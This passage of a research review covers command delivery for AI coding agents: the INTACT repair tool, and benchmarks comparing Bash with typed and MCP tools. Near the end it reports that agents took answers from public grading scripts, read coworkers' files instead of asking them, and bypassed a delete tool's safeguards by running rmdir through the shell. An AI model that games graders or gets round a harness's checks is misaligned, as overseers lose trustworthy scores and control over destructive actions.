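As a control, the researchers replayed 187 lost pairs in which no command had changed. None passed, which is good evidence that the repair affects only delivery. Of the 36 pairs that INTACT did not recover, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had given up after a misleading error. The other two used a construct that INTACT does not support. On the Aider path, repairing only the launch recovered 31 pairs, while repairing only the arguments recovered none because the quotes were gone before that step.

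INTACT also helped agents that were still working on a task. On the Aider path, three older models together passed 26 of 201 attempts without INTACT and 127 with it. Without INTACT, giving the agent up to ten tries per task and test results showing whether it had succeeded raised the total to only 50.

If no safe channel exists, INTACT refuses the command and tells the agent what did not run. For example, `cmd.exe` stops at the first line break, so INTACT refuses to send it a multi-line command. The agent can then save the program in a file. Without the refusal, an empty program could run and return zero, and the agent might continue as if the command had succeeded.

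The same researchers developed INTACT and the benchmark, and a commercial product uses the tool, so an independent test would be useful. INTACT is fast enough to use. The version for Claude Code added a median of 4 milliseconds to each command it rerouted, although a version that replaces the shell for several other harnesses added 396. A bigger practical concern is that an approval prompt or a static analyzer could receive an encoded string or the name of a temporary file instead of the command itself. Yang and colleagues therefore advise applying the harness's permission rules to the original command.

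### The case for keeping a shell

Delivering commands to the shell faithfully would matter less if agents didn't need a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares four agent setups on two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and law. Some agents had only typed tools, some had only Bash, some had both, and some wrote small programs that could call the typed tools but not a shell. The table gives average scores, which include credit for partly finished tasks.

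| Available to the agent | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

Agents with only Bash also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than agents with only typed tools, partly because a shell command can combine several steps. On TheAgentCompany, 94% of the Bash agents' calls contained a pipe, a loop, a here-document or a similar construct. An agent with typed tools often has to read each result and copy the relevant part into the next call.

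Part of the typed tools' disadvantage in this comparison reflects missing tools rather than the form of the calls. None of the 60 tools that the researchers wrote for TheAgentCompany can run a program, and the gap was widest in software engineering, where running programs is much of the work. The missing tools are still an argument for the shell, because someone has to foresee and build every typed operation, while a shell can start any program on the machine. *MCPWorld* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that used MCP tools, which succeeded on 40.0% of hard tasks when they also had a Bash tool and 26.7% when they did not.

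These benchmarks score finished tasks, so they don't show how many commands changed in delivery. Mak and colleagues also ran their agents in Unix shells, where such changes are rare. Windows would be a harder test because Git Bash can damage some commands there, including here-documents.

Familiarity is the other main argument for shells. Models have learned from decades of manuals, scripts and forum answers about Unix commands, and from far fewer examples of any particular typed tool. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes how agents keep choosing a tool its maker has retired, because most of the examples they learned from use it. (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people operate by typing commands.) Habit also causes problems, as when models put double quotes around wildcards without being asked.

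Direct comparisons have not settled whether typed tools or shell commands use fewer tokens. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave agents one GitHub task to complete with either typed MCP tools or the `gh` command. Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the MCP version used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the `gh` version, with a median of 0.93. Each version failed 3 of 19 runs. The choice of harness made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of interface.

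One of their early MCP runs failed because of an expansion error outside any shell. A settings file gave the MCP server's password as a variable name, in a form the harness did not expand, so the server started with the variable's name as its password and GitHub rejected every call. The cost and the partial result looked ordinary, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable.

### Structured data inside a shell command

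Poehnelt's *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches, advising toolmakers to write command-line programs that accept JSON and describe their own input formats. In Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz tested part of this advice with two versions of `podctl`, an invented program that sets up online services. One version takes separate options such as `--region us-east-1`, and the other takes all the settings as one piece of JSON after `--json`. Each of five models had to pass more than 30 values to each version, five times.

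All 25 runs with separate options gave the right result. With JSON, the three strongest models also succeeded every time, but MAI-Code-1-Flash succeeded in 3 of 5 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2 of 5. JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much, mostly because of retries. In its three failed runs, Haiku wrote correct JSON but could not pass it through PowerShell, even after trying files, pipes, Base64 and `cmd.exe`.

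Both versions of `podctl` received their input through a shell, so the test doesn't show that shells are better than typed tools, though the title could suggest it. The JSON was one long shell argument full of double quotes, which is close to the worst case for PowerShell. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same task in Bash on a Mac, JSON cost 1.5 times as much as separate options, compared with 9 times in PowerShell. A typed tool would have received the same JSON without a shell. The separate options were also easy to pass, because none of their values contained a space, a quote or a dollar sign. A service description such as `Ana's "test" server` would have needed careful quoting in both versions.

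### Using both

Mak and colleagues recommend Bash when a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programs that call typed tools when the company's rules require a fixed list of operations. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a shell, which gives an agent everything the user's account can do, and an MCP server, which offers only the operations it declares. While developing their tests, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell sometimes took answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them. The researchers had to block both.

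Many harnesses offer a shell alongside typed tools, so a typed tool's protections only work if the agent uses it. Alier Forment and colleagues found that agents frequently ignored the interface they were supposed to use. In the Cursor accident of June 2026, the agent ran `rmdir` through the shell, although Cursor had a separate tool for deleting files. A path check in the delete tool would not have applied to that command. A harness therefore also has to limit what the shell can delete, for example with a sandbox that lets it write only inside the project.
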